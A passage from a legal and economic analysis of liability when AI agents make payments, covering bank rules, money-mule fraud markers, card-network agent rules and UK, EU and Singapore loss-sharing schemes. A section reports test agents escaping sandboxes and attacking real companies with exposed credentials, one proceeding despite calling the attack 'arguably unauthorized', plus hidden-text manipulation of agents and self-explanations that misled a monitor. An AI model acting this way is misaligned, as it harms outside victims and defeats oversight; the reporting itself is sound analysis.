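Firms may get little sympathy when they disown their software. Riedl and Desai mention an airline chatbot that authorized a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed. Blycha and colleagues note that in that dispute, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. But the customer was an individual relying on information from the airline's website. A supplier that deals with businesses every day might have more reason to question an unusual order.

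The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets individuals cancel a mistake they made while dealing with someone else's program if they got no chance to correct it. That rule wouldn't help a shop whose own agent ordered too much stock.

### Limits and approvals

The shop can improve its position at step 2 by giving the bank written limits. The official comments mention a maximum amount, a restriction on which accounts may be used, and a list of approved recipients. If the bank accepted such a list and then wired $40,000 to somebody who wasn't on it, it couldn't prove it had followed the shop's instructions. It would also struggle to claim apparent authority, because it knew the agent wasn't allowed to make the payment.

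The shop has to give these limits to the bank as well as the agent, early enough for the bank to act on them. The bank may ignore an instruction that conflicts with its written agreement with the shop. The agent must also be unable to change the limits.

Courts have differed on whether transfer limits count as part of a bank's security procedure when judging if the procedure is reasonable. The First Circuit agreed with the trial court that Patco's ACH limit didn't count, while the Eighth Circuit counted the daily limits that BancorpSouth had offered. In either case, a bank has to follow a limit it has agreed to.

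Dual control would probably have saved Choice's $440,000, since the thief had only one employee's login. A firm that uses an agent could sensibly have the agent prepare payments and a person with a separate login approve them. Choice refused dual control because often only one person was in the office, and a small firm may want an agent for the same reason. But if the firm gives the agent both logins, the agent can approve its own payments, and the firm will probably bear the loss because the bank followed a reasonable procedure.

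A firm should be especially careful about signing a waiver. If a bank offers extra checks for payments by agents and the firm declines them in writing, the bank can make the argument BancorpSouth made. A firm could also ask the bank to accept part of the loss from unauthorized payments. Article 4A allows such agreements, but a small firm probably has little bargaining power.

### Can the firm recover from its provider or insurer?

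Article 4A doesn't decide what the agent provider owes the shop. That depends on their contract and on general law.

Overreach is probably easier to prove than negligence in a manipulation case. If the provider promised that the agent would follow spending rules, the shop can show the rule about existing suppliers and the wire to a new one. If an attacker manipulated the agent, the provider may say it never promised to stop every attack, or that the shop shouldn't have let the agent read invoices from strangers.

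For card payments, Visa requires providers of agent payments to register with it, verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user allowed and keep records of each transaction. Goodwin notes that following such rules doesn't protect a provider from customers' claims. The records could help a customer prove a claim. A firm whose agent sends wires would need to write similar duties into its contract.

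Even a strong claim may be worth little if the contract caps the provider's liability. Ocean Bank's agreement with Patco, for example, made the bank liable only for gross negligence and for no more than six months of fees. If the shop paid its provider $200 a month under a similar clause, it could recover at most $1,200 of its $40,000. Before giving an agent a login, a firm should look for such a cap and try to negotiate an exception for payments the agent makes outside its limits.

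Insurance could cover more, depending on the policy's wording. A crime policy that covers theft by employees and fraud by outsiders may pay after a stolen login. If someone manipulated the agent, the insurer could object that the order came from software the firm had authorized. If the agent overreached, there may have been no theft or fraud, so the policy might not apply.

The firm should therefore ask its insurer, in writing, whether the policy treats an AI agent as an authorized user and whether it excludes losses caused by authorized users or by AI. It should also ask whether a lower limit applies when someone deceives the firm into paying. A policy with $1 million of crime cover could pay only $10,000 of a $40,000 loss from that kind of fraud.

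## What if the agent used the account to harm other people?

When banks respond to an account takeover, they assume that the account owner is the one who lost money. But an agent can also use its owner's account to take money from other people, and then the owner looks like a suspect.

Suppose an owner asks an agent to sell a bicycle online. The agent sells it to four different buyers for $600 each and uses the money to pay the owner's bills. Three of the buyers never get a bicycle and report fraud to their banks. The owner's bank sees strangers paying money in, the money going straight out again, and fraud reports from other banks. The owner is $1,800 better off at the buyers' expense and may not know it.

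An agent could also pass on stolen money. If its owner tells it to find easy freelance work, it might accept a job receiving and forwarding payments, which is one way criminals recruit money mules. Or it could spend the owner's money on an attack. According to Anthropic, during a hacking test in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to use payment credentials and find cryptocurrency to buy a phone number it needed for a real attack.

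Riedl and Desai distinguish agents that exceed their users' wishes from users who use agents to do harm. A bank would see the same $600 payments in both cases. There seems to be no public case yet of a bank treating a customer as a suspect because of what an AI agent did, so the closest precedent is the unwitting money mule, a person who moves stolen money without knowing it is stolen.

### How banks treat unwitting mules

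The best evidence comes from the UK, where the Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between customers and financial firms and publishes its decisions. One decision, *DRN-5244285*, concerns Mr A, a Monzo customer. Another bank told Monzo that the victim of an impersonation scam had sent £300 to Mr A's account. In July 2024 Monzo closed the account and put a marker against his name in the Cifas database, which companies use to share fraud data. Mr A found out about the marker when his main bank also closed his account.

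Banks often start by freezing the account. In *DRN 5639795*, another of the ombudsman's cases, HSBC learned in March 2024 that someone had paid a customer, Mr M, £600 for goods in an apparent fraud. It blocked some uses of his account, asked him where the money came from and reviewed his payments. The review found "no financial crime concerns" for the period up to May 2025, but HSBC later decided that he was acting as a mule, closed the account and filed a marker.

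A freeze can do a lot of damage even if the bank hasn't accused the customer of anything. *Property completion delayed by frozen digital bank account* (Loc, 2026) describes a couple who couldn't access a £37,000 house deposit for nearly three weeks while Revolut carried out a "routine security review."

A bank that suspects a crime also files a suspicious activity report with the authorities. In the US, the law forbids the bank from telling the customer that it has filed one. In the UK, bank staff can commit a crime by telling a customer about a report if that is likely to harm an investigation. The owner of the bicycle-selling agent might therefore hear only that the account is under review.

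The marker may do the most lasting harm. Lipson's *Locked out*, an investigation for the consumer group Which?, reports that a marker can stay in the database for six years and that hundreds of banks, lenders, insurers and phone companies can see it. A customer with a marker may struggle to get a mortgage or even a phone contract. The marker doesn't appear on the customer's credit report, and the bank doesn't have to tell them about it.

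In principle, a bank needs "clear, relevant and rigorous" evidence to file a marker, and it must give the customer a chance to explain. Monzo argued that Mr A's marker should stay because a mule doesn't need to know about the crime. The ombudsman ordered Monzo to remove it because the rules require evidence that the customer knew about the fraud and took part.

Banks can close accounts on weaker evidence. In *DRN 5481312*, an ombudsman investigator thought a customer, Mr S, had been an unwitting mule and recommended that Monzo remove his marker and pay him £100. But the investigator said Monzo's terms allowed it to close his account.

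The gap between the two standards is reflected in figures from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which found that 25 UK firms closed nearly 200,000 mule accounts between January 2022 and September 2023 but reported only 37% of them to the database. The customers who went unreported weren't all innocent. According to Professional Security's *FCA on money mules*, some firms had policies against filing cases that involved small losses, attempted fraud or customers of certain ages. The FCA wants firms to improve their filing, which could lead to more markers against both guilty and innocent customers.

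### How often do people clear their names?

Nobody seems to publish the share of unwitting mules who clear their names. The closest figures are those Lipson obtained for 2022–23. The ombudsman received at least 1,155 complaints that mentioned Cifas and was upholding about 31% of such complaints. It upheld 25% of at least 1,389 complaints about closed current accounts.

These rates don't show how many markers are wrong, because people with a good case are more likely to complain. Cifas told Lipson that the ombudsman overturns very few markers compared with the 409,000 cases its members recorded in 2022. But people can't complain about a marker they don't know about, so the small number of successful complaints is weak evidence that the other markers are correct.

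The number of people affected is growing. In 2025, companies recorded more than 206,000 cases of "misuse of facility," the category that covers mule accounts, up 43% from 2024, according to the law firm Gherson's *What is Fraudscape 2026*. The FCA's *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026) shows that UK firms ended 453,230 customer relationships over financial crime in 2024/25, about ten times as many as in 2016/17. That figure covers every kind of financial crime and may count the same person more than once if several firms dropped them.

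Clearing a customer's name takes months. The customer first asks Cifas for their data and complains to the bank that filed the marker, which has eight weeks to respond. They can then ask Cifas for a review, and go to the ombudsman if that fails. Cifas' *Complaints Form* requires the bank's final response before a review. In 2025/26 the ombudsman resolved almost half of all its cases, which cover everything from car loans to insurance, within three months, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*. If the bank takes its full eight weeks and the ombudsman takes three months, the customer waits about five months, not counting any review by Cifas.

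Mr A waited longer. The ombudsman issued a provisional decision in his favor in May 2025, ten months after Monzo closed his account. A lawyer who handles these disputes told Lipson that one client's marker took two years to remove.

Banks very rarely reopen an account after a successful complaint, and the compensation is small. In *DRN 5813514*, the ombudsman awarded a man £200 after a marker caused him anxiety and led two banks to close his accounts. Mr A got no compensation, because Monzo hadn't seen the evidence that later cleared him.

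### The victim and the suspect

The table compares the treatment of a takeover victim, mostly under US rules for consumers, with that of a suspected money mule in the UK.

| Stage | Takeover victim | Suspected mule |
|---|---|---|
| How it starts | The owner or the bank notices a strange payment | Another bank often reports money that reached the account |
| Freeze | Keeps the thief away from the owner's money | Keeps the owner away from it too |
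| Explanation | The bank must give written reasons if it rejects the claim | The bank may be unable to give its reasons |
| Money in the meantime | Provisional credit if the investigation takes more than ten business days | No equivalent |
| Proof | The bank must show that the owner authorized the payment | The bank needs strong evidence for a marker but can close the account with less |
| Ending | The owner gets back the account or a replacement | The account usually stays closed, even if the owner wins a complaint |

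An account owner can be both a victim and a suspect. A thief who takes over an account can use it to receive other victims' money, and the owner's bank may notice that money before it notices the takeover. Lipson found a case in which a bank filed a marker without considering whether the customer was a victim of attempted fraud or identity theft. The ombudsman's remedy included £100.

The owner of the bicycle-selling agent would probably start in the right-hand column. Moving to the left would be harder for this owner than for a theft victim, because the owner chose the agent and asked it to sell something.

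### When developers' own agents attacked outsiders

In 2026 several AI developers had to explain attacks by their own agents on other companies. OpenAI published the most detailed account. In July, during internal hacking tests, agents that were supposed to have no internet access broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents used Hugging Face credentials that had been exposed on the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized," but went ahead.

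Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and the company connected the alert to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its role on July 21. OpenAI described the incident as evidence that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed."

Anthropic then searched its own records and found that Claude models had broken into three organizations, which it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026). It later found a fourth incident. In each test, Claude was told to break into a fictional target and that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In the most serious case of misbehavior, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen real systems ran the package, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them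 to get into a security company's database.

On July 27, four days after it began its search, Anthropic notified the three organizations it knew about. The two it reached hadn't noticed anything, although the earliest of those incidents dated from April.

Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

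The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October. It is now preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report described by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales for breaking the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. But the Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers these tests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

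These companies didn't want their agents to attack outsiders, just as the bicycle's owner didn't want the agent to sell it four times. But the companies are much less clearly innocent than an ordinary customer would be. They had told their agents to hack something, whereas the owner only asked for a sale. They had also removed safeguards that their public products have, and they had the expertise and records to notice the attacks sooner. Anthropic acknowledged that checking the internet connection and monitoring the tests as they ran could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely.

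OpenAI also had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for each other and getting onto the internet. The people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't realize how significant this was. The research groups METR and Redwood Research later published an independent analysis of the attack, but OpenAI had asked them to cover only July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period begins about six weeks after the first sighting, so it's a poor basis for judging what the company should have known.

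The people whose Hugging Face credentials the agents used are better examples of innocent account owners, and so is a customer of the cloud company Modal. An OpenAI agent took over an application this customer was running and kept a foothold there for later attacks. An investigator who looked only at the source of such an attack might have suspected the customer. But none of these people had chosen the agent, so they were in the same position as someone whose login was stolen, which is easier to defend.

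### What would show that an owner is innocent?

The mule cases and the developers' incidents suggest four kinds of evidence. The table applies them to the bicycle sale.

| Evidence | Innocent owner | Negligent owner | Complicit owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | "Sell my bicycle" | "Make me $2,000 by Friday, I don't care how" | "Take payment for bicycles we don't have" |
| Permissions | Approves each sale | Turns off approvals and never looks at the sales | Gives the agent accounts in other people's names |
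| Warnings | Stops the agent after the first complaint | Sees a complaint and lets the agent continue | Tells the agent how to put off angry buyers |
| Reporting | Calls the bank the same day and sets the money aside | Waits until several buyers have complained | Moves the money before the bank can freeze it |

*Instructions* are the most useful because they show what the owner wanted before anything went wrong. Similar messages cleared Mr A. His WhatsApp conversations showed that he was trying to help a close friend pay for medical care and thought the £300 was a loan toward it. His bank records supported this, since he had put some of his own money toward the payment before the disputed £300 arrived, which a mule would have had no reason to do.

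*Permissions* are weaker evidence of intent. An owner who lets an agent sell things without approval may be lazy or have accepted the provider's default settings. A bank should give more weight to evidence that the owner deliberately switched off a safeguard, especially if the product displayed a warning about doing so.

Someone who is innocent at first can become culpable by continuing after a warning. In *DRN 6268296*, Mr I accepted a job over a messaging app as a "financial assistant," receiving money and sending it on for a daily fee. The ombudsman accepted that criminals might have tricked him at first, but other banks had already raised concerns by the time the money reached his HSBC account. Similarly, an agent's owner could be innocent of the first double sale and negligent about the fourth. That depends on when the owner saw the complaint, not when the agent read it in the owner's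 inbox.

Reporting quickly helps, but it doesn't make up for a doubtful explanation. In *DRN 5889141*, Mr C said he had alerted his banks as soon as he realized he was moving stolen money. The ombudsman's investigator still had concerns about how he explained the money in his account.

Negligence is the hardest category for the fraud database. A bank must have evidence that the customer knew about the fraud, which seems to rule out markers for people who were only careless. But Cifas also tells its members not to file a case if the customer "could not have reasonably protected themselves." A bank could read that as permission to file against a customer who could have, such as an owner who never checked what the agent was selling. Requiring evidence of knowledge fits the ombudsman's decisions better. It also makes more sense, because banks use markers to warn other companies about likely fraudsters,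 whereas a careless owner mainly needs a different agent.

Even if the owner were cleared of fraud, the buyers could still ask for their money back, and the sales might bind the owner under agency law.

### Could the bank get this evidence in time?

A bank has to freeze the money before it has this evidence, since an instant payment takes seconds. It can wait for the evidence before it closes the account or files a marker, because the freeze already protects the buyers' money. A short freeze would also be much easier for an innocent owner to put up with than six years in a fraud database.

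The bank would already have evidence of when the owner called, what warnings the bank sent and, if the agent used a token, what permissions the agent had. Only the owner and the agent provider can supply the agent's instructions. The provider may have no contract with the bank and may refuse to share a customer's conversations without the customer's consent.

The owner could give that consent or send the records directly, but only if they know the agent is relevant to the bank's review. If the bank asks where $600 came from without explaining why, the owner may answer "I sold my bicycle" and not mention the agent. Banks could avoid this by asking every customer under review whether any software or AI agent can use the account. Because every customer under review would get the question, it wouldn't reveal whether the bank had filed a suspicious activity report.

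An agent's statement that its owner approved a sale is weak evidence, because an agent's explanation of its actions may be wrong. In July Anthropic said that its models had attacked real companies because they believed the targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September, saying it shouldn't have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed." One of the automated monitors Anthropic tested had also concluded from Mythos 5's stated reasoning that no real harm was taking place. A timestamped copy of the owner's instructions is much stronger evidence, particularly if it comes from the provider and not from screenshots that the owner could have edited. Even then, a dishonest owner could have given the agent harmless written instructions and arranged the fraud elsewhere.

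The bank needs to know what the owner knew and asked the agent to do, and a few pages of conversation might be enough to show that. It doesn't need to find out why the agent misbehaved, which took Anthropic weeks with full access to its own models.

The bank may also learn from other customers' accounts. If the same agent sells nonexistent goods from 500 accounts on the same day, the owners are unlikely to be working together. A bank that could identify the agent would see this pattern before interviewing anyone, though it would still have to rule out the possibility that a criminal group had opened all the accounts.

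Banks don't always ask before filing a marker, even when the rules require it. In *DRN 5807131*, the ombudsman found that Revolut hadn't investigated properly before filing one against Miss S. The marker stayed and Revolut paid her nothing, because a proper investigation would have led to the same result. That is fair to Revolut in her case, but it also means a bank risks little by filing a marker before asking.

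Owners have a stronger reason to act quickly. In *DRN 4524149*, a man at first declined to give Clydesdale Bank and the ombudsman his evidence. Once he did, the ombudsman concluded that he had probably been an unwitting money mule, and Clydesdale agreed to remove the fraud marker. But the ombudsman proposed no further compensation, because the bank had acted reasonably on what it knew. An agent's owner who deletes the app in a panic could lose the evidence.

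## Which way of sharing the loss would suit agents?

US law makes a consumer who shares a bank password with an agent responsible for most of what the agent does, and a firm usually has no more protection. Other payment rules divide losses differently. US credit card rules put many losses on merchants. The UK makes two banks share the cost of a scam, the EU plans to widen its refunds, and Singapore sets an order in which companies pay before the customer does. The card networks have done the most to adapt their rules to agents, but they haven't settled who pays when an agent gets a purchase wrong.

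### US credit cards

The $50 limit on a cardholder's liability may not apply if the agent had apparent authority to use the card, so cardholders often get more protection from their right to dispute charges for goods they didn't accept.

*The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, part of the law firm FBT Gibbons' series on shopping agents, describes an agent that is told to buy a replacement filter and buys the wrong one at double the price. A consumer who paid from a bank account may have no right to a refund, but a credit card holder could refuse the filter, dispute the charge and withhold the disputed amount while the card issuer investigates. A cardholder who installs the filter and then dislikes it has a weak case, because the right to dispute a charge doesn't cover complaints about the quality of goods the cardholder has accepted.

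Merchants usually pay for these disputes. Goodwin notes that large merchants can pass the risk to agent providers by contract, while small ones are less likely to have the bargaining power. Merchants also pay indirectly, through fees that fund the card networks' zero-liability promises and dispute rights, which go beyond federal law, according to the Consumer Bankers Association. If merchants raise prices to cover the fees, every shopper pays a little toward other people's disputes.

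Visa processed 106 million disputes worldwide in 2025, 35% more than in 2019. Growth in card use may explain part of the increase. Disputes involving agents would add to a system that already handles about 290,000 disputes a day.

### What the card networks require of agents

Card networks divide online purchases into those the cardholder takes part in and those a merchant charges later to a saved card, with the cardholder's earlier permission. An agent that waits two weeks for a price to drop and then buys from a shop its owner has never used fits neither group. FBT Gibbons explains that the agent can also fail the usual identity check, because the card issuer sees a computer in a data center with no typing or screen taps and asks for a text code that the agent may be unable to receive.

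Visa's new framework for agent purchases dates from April 18, 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). Visa's rules now require identity checks and a token in place of the card number. Visa's developer documentation shows how a provider can meet these requirements. The user sets up a passkey, a login method that often relies on a fingerprint or face scan, and uses it to approve an instruction to the agent. The provider registers the instruction with Visa and can later update or cancel it. According to Visa's *Security and Trust*, agent purchases also carry their own identifiers so that banks can apply different risk rules to them.

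Mastercard's public transaction rules don't mention agents, so the company sets its requirements for them through its products. Digital Transactions' *Eye on Agentic Commerce* reported that Mastercard registers and verifies each agent before letting it use the network. Mastercard also offers Verifiable Intent, which PYMNTS's *Payment Networks Ready Infrastructure for Agentic Commerce at Scale* describes as a tamper-resistant record of what the user authorized. Its software for organizations can enforce spending limits. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reported that both networks are working with the payments company Ant International on a shared way to identify agents.

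These requirements make it easier to establish which agent bought something, but they do much less to establish who pays when a purchase is disputed. Reshmi Suresh, who leads work on shopping agents at the payment processor Worldpay, says outright fraud is reasonably well covered, since the card issuer generally carries the fraud risk if the agent proved its identity and used a proper token. But in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, she finds no clear answer when a shopper says the agent misunderstood or exceeded an instruction. Worldpay serves merchants and wants rules that spare them "undue burden," but the gap she describes is real. American Express has promised to back cardholders' purchases by registered agents, which still leaves unsettled what the merchant absorbs.

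Visa's rules seem to lean toward leaving the loss with the cardholder. TinyFish's newsletter article *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* quotes them as holding the cardholder responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction." A network rule can't remove the $50 limit on a cardholder's liability when a criminal uses the card without any authority, but it could discourage a bank from refunding a purchase by an agent that went beyond what the user allowed.

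Neither network's public dispute guide has a category for agents. A bank employee handling the swimsuit purchase would have to file it as a stolen card or as a problem with the goods, although the card wasn't stolen and the swimsuit may be exactly what the shop advertised. Visa requires order confirmations to be available for 120 days, which is about as long as customers have to start a dispute. If a customer waits until the last week, the confirmation may be gone before the merchant replies.

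Protection also depends on how the agent pays. Under Coinbase's x402 protocol, an agent can pay a website in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to the value of ordinary money. The payment settles instantly, and nobody has a right to reverse it. An agent that picks the cheapest way to pay could therefore give up its owner's dispute rights to save a small fee.

### The UK

A UK bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the business day after it learns of it. The customer may owe up to £35, and usually nothing for payments made after they report the problem. UK law has no direct equivalent of the American exception for people to whom the customer gave a password, but a customer who failed to protect their password, deliberately or through gross negligence, can bear the whole loss.

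Typing a password into an agent is deliberate, and the bank's terms probably forbid it. But if the law required strong customer authentication and the bank didn't, the bank still bears the loss from an unauthorized payment unless the customer committed fraud. Strong customer authentication means checking at least two of three things: something the customer knows, something they have, and a physical trait such as a fingerprint. A bank that let an agent send £2,000 to a new payee with only a password would struggle to make the customer bear the loss.

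The UK rule that suits agents best applies to licensed payment initiation services. If an unauthorized payment goes through one of these firms, the customer's bank refunds the customer first, so the customer never has to work out which company failed. The firm must then compensate the bank if the firm was responsible, and it has to prove that its part of the payment worked properly. The rule would cover an agent provider with such a license, but not one that logs in with a shared password.

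Since October 7, 2024, UK banks have also had to reimburse most victims of authorized push payment scams, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank pays, then collects half from the bank that received the money. It may deduct up to £100, and it can refuse a customer who lied or was grossly negligent. Neither the deduction nor the negligence exception applies to a customer whose vulnerability made them easier to deceive.

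The Payment Systems Regulator, which introduced the scheme, has reported that victims get back nearly nine-tenths of the money they lose to the scams the scheme covers, up from about two-thirds in 2023, when reimbursement was largely voluntary. The figures aren't fully comparable, and the newer one leaves out scams paid by card, sent abroad or routed through an account the victim controls. Still, splitting the cost hasn't stopped banks from paying. It also gives the receiving bank a reason to look for money mules among its own customers, because each one can now cost it up to £42,500 per claim.

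The scheme was designed for cases where a person is deceived, so it fits a manipulated agent awkwardly. A criminal who hides text in an invoice deceives the agent, and the owner may never have seen the invoice. The owner could argue that the criminal deceived them through the agent, just as a fraudster might deceive a company through its bookkeeper. If that argument failed, the owner would have to show that the payment was unauthorized. It would be strange if both arguments failed, because the law would then protect someone who personally fell for a fake invoice but not someone whose agent did.

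The scheme usually doesn't cover overreach or a payment to the wrong plumber, because no criminal is involved. If the agent supplied the wrong account number, the bank isn't liable for using it, but it must make reasonable efforts to get the money back.

### The EU

EU refund rules closely resemble the UK's because both come from a 2015 directive. Under the EU rules, the customer bears up to €50 of the loss. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number before a customer approves a transfer. That could catch a payment to the wrong plumber if a person, rather than the agent, reads the warning.

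Suresh notes that strong customer authentication can stop an agent from completing a purchase. Visa addresses this by having the user approve the instruction with a passkey. In July 2026, Visa announced live purchases by agents in Europe with more than 30 card issuers and four merchants, according to TinyFish. Visa says each purchase is linked to a verified user and their explicit instruction. A successful purchase shows that the technology works, but it doesn't show how a dispute over the purchase would be resolved.

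A new EU Payment Services Regulation will change who bears the loss from some scams. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, provisionally agreed to it on November 27, 2025. Banks get well over a year to prepare after it is formally published, so the older refund rules still apply in December 2026.

Under the agreement, banks must refund customers who send money to a criminal posing as their bank, and must cover losses if they lack adequate fraud controls. An online platform that knew about fraudulent content and left it up can owe money to the bank that refunded the victim. The agreement also treats a payment that a fraudster starts or alters as unauthorized. Hidden text that swaps an account number arguably alters the payment, so this rule could help the owner of a manipulated agent, but it would not help an owner whose agent overreached.

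EU law on defective products won't fill this gap. A revised directive, which applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, covers software, including AI. But it compensates people for injury, damaged property and destroyed data, not for purely financial losses such as an emptied account.

The European Commission also proposed a Digital Fairness Act in November 2026, which has no legal force until the Parliament and the Council agree on a text. The Commission's 2025 consultation for the act covered manipulative website design, addictive features and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. Such rules would matter most for an agent provider that steers users toward a partner's products. They wouldn't by themselves determine whether a bank should refund a payment.

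### Singapore

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework took effect on December 16, 2024. It covers phishing scams in which a criminal poses as a real organization, gets a customer to enter their login details on a fake website or app, and uses them to make payments. The financial regulator and the telecoms regulator each set a short list of duties, and responsibility for the loss follows a fixed order:

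1. If the bank failed in one of its duties, it bears the whole loss.
2. If the bank met its duties but a telecoms company failed in one of its own, the telecoms company bears the whole loss.
3. If both met their duties, the customer bears it, but can still take a complaint to a dispute resolution center.

The banks must block high-risk actions for 12 hours after someone activates a new digital security token, send real-time alerts about outgoing payments, and give customers a way to freeze their own accounts at any hour. They must also hold or block payments, or alert the customer, when somebody is rapidly draining a large account. Telecoms companies must filter out texts with known malicious links and block any texts that come through unauthorized senders.

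An investigator under the framework only has to check whether the companies did what the lists require, which takes much less time than judging how careful the customer was. The framework also leaves little room for false claims, because a customer who lies gets nothing if both companies met their duties. But an honest customer also gets nothing in that case, and a company has little reason to do more than its list requires, even if an extra step would be cheap.

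The framework excludes payments that the customer authorized and losses caused by malware, so it would cover few agent cases. Under separate Singaporean guidelines, customers bear the loss from an unauthorized payment if their own recklessness was the main cause. Deliberately sharing an access code can count as reckless.

The order itself would be easy to adapt. Regulators could replace the telecoms company with the agent provider and give it duties such as enforcing the user's spending limits, recording instructions and stopping the agent within minutes of a request.

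| Design | Manipulated agent | Overreaching agent | Mistaken agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit cards | Dispute is possible, but apparent authority may defeat the $50 limit | Owner can refuse the goods, usually at the merchant's expense | Owner can refuse the wrong goods, but not after accepting them |
| UK | Probably the best current fit, if deceiving the agent counts as deceiving its owner | Poor fit, unless the provider is licensed and the payment counts as unauthorized | Bank only has to help with recovery |
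| EU | Better under the new regulation if the criminal altered the payment | Much like the UK | Name check may prevent the mistake |
| Singapore | Covered only if it resembles phishing | Not covered | Not covered |

Only the credit card rules give much protection to the owner of an overreaching agent, and they charge the loss to a merchant who may have done nothing wrong.

### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply?

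A common principle in the economics of law is that a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the "cheapest cost avoider." The aim is to encourage prevention, not to punish. A company that has to pay for a loss will spend money on preventing it until prevention costs more than the loss.

In this invented example, an agent has 100,000 users and each year makes 200 payments that they didn't permit. The payments average $1,000, so the total yearly loss is $200,000. Four groups could each do something about it. The figures in the table are also made up.

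| Who acts | Cost of acting | Loss prevented | Loss remaining | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| The provider limits the agent to approved payees | $50,000 | $160,000 | $40,000 | $90,000 |
| Banks phone owners about unusual payments | $150,000 | $120,000 | $80,000 | $230,000 |
| Merchants confirm orders with the owner | $300,000 | $40,000 | $160,000 | $460,000 |
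| Each user spends an hour a year checking, at $20 an hour | $2,000,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $2,100,000 |

With these numbers, the provider should bear the loss, because it would spend $50,000 to avoid paying $160,000. A bank that had to bear the loss would pay the full $200,000 rather than spend $150,000 to reduce it by $120,000. Making users pay would prevent almost nothing, because a user's average loss is $2 a year, too little to justify spending an hour on prevention.

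A bank that bore the loss might still get the provider to act, for example by refusing to connect agents that don't limit whom they can pay. When companies can bargain like this, it matters less who initially bears the loss. But bargaining requires a contract, and the bank and the provider have none when a customer shares a password with the agent. Users can't easily bargain either, because they would need to compare how often different agents misbehave, and nobody publishes those rates.

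Real costs could reverse the order. Banks would be the cheapest preventers if they could stop 80% of the bad payments by sending a secure confirmation to the owner's phone, at a cost of $20,000 a year. Uchibeke's tests of similar payment checks suggest that the provider's fix would work, at least against payments to unapproved recipients.

Who can most easily prevent the loss also depends on the type of case. The provider is best placed to make an agent ignore hidden text, but the criminal's bank may be better placed to notice that a week-old account has just received payments from 30 strangers. If an agent pays the wrong plumber because its owner said only "pay the plumber" and has two plumbers in their contacts, the owner could easily have prevented the mistake by adding a name.

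Honest merchants are seldom the party that can prevent a loss most cheaply, because they can't see the owner's instructions. They can still take some cheap precautions, such as showing return terms before the agent pays and querying an order for 20 identical coats. But a seller that plants hidden text in its own product page to attract agents should bear the whole loss.

### Spreading the loss

Spreading losses matters as well as preventing them. A $2,000 loss can leave a household unable to pay its rent, whereas 100,000 users would barely notice paying two cents each to cover it. This is an argument for making a company bear losses that it can spread through its prices, even if it can't prevent them.

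In the invented example, the provider's total cost of $90,000 comes to 90 cents per user per year. The provider spreads that cost among the people who use the agent. If banks or merchants bore the cost, much of it would fall on people who have never used an agent. A provider whose agent misbehaves more often would also have to charge more, so customers could learn something about the agent's safety from its price.

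A bank has an advantage because it will almost certainly be able to pay. If a faulty update misdirected $2,000 from each of 10,000 accounts, a young company might not have the $20 million to refund. EU and UK law requires payment initiation services to hold insurance or a comparable guarantee against a similar risk. Regulators could require the same of any provider whose agents can move money.

More people might also use agents if they were better protected. In Worldpay's research, 45% of consumers were ready to let an agent complete a purchase, and half said fraud protections would make them trust one more. Worldpay earns money when people buy things, and people often don't do what they tell surveys they will. However, debit cards did spread under a law that capped their users' losses.

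### Would insured users become careless?

If somebody else pays for an agent's mistakes, its owner may give vaguer instructions or switch off the approval step. Insurers usually deal with this by making the customer pay part of each loss. A $50 share would probably do little to make users more careful in advance, because only one payment per 500 users goes wrong each year in the invented example, so the average user would pay ten cents a year. The $50 share would do more to discourage complaints about small purchases that the owner simply regrets.

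Tying the owner's share to a few recorded actions that the owner controls would work better. An owner who turns off approvals after a clear warning, or reads an alert and waits four days to call, could pay more. The rule shouldn't depend on whether the owner acted like a "reasonable" agent user, because nobody yet knows what that means, and companies would use the uncertainty to reject claims.

Providers need reasons to be careful too. A provider that can blame any loss on the user's carelessness might ship its product with approvals switched off and a warning deep in its terms. A disabled safeguard should therefore count against the user only if it was on by default and the user turned it off.

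### "My agent went rogue"

Suresh expects some shoppers to commit first-party fraud by claiming that their agent acted without permission when they actually wanted the purchase. Such claims are easy to make and hard to disprove, particularly since agents do sometimes exceed their authority.

Suppose easy refunds led to 100 false claims of $1,000 each in the invented example. They would cost the provider another $100,000, more than twice the $40,000 in genuine losses that remain after it limits payees, and raise its total cost from 90 cents to $1.90 per user. The provider would still have a reason to make the service safer, because limiting payees would save it $160,000 in genuine losses. But if false claims grew much larger, honest users might refuse to pay for them.

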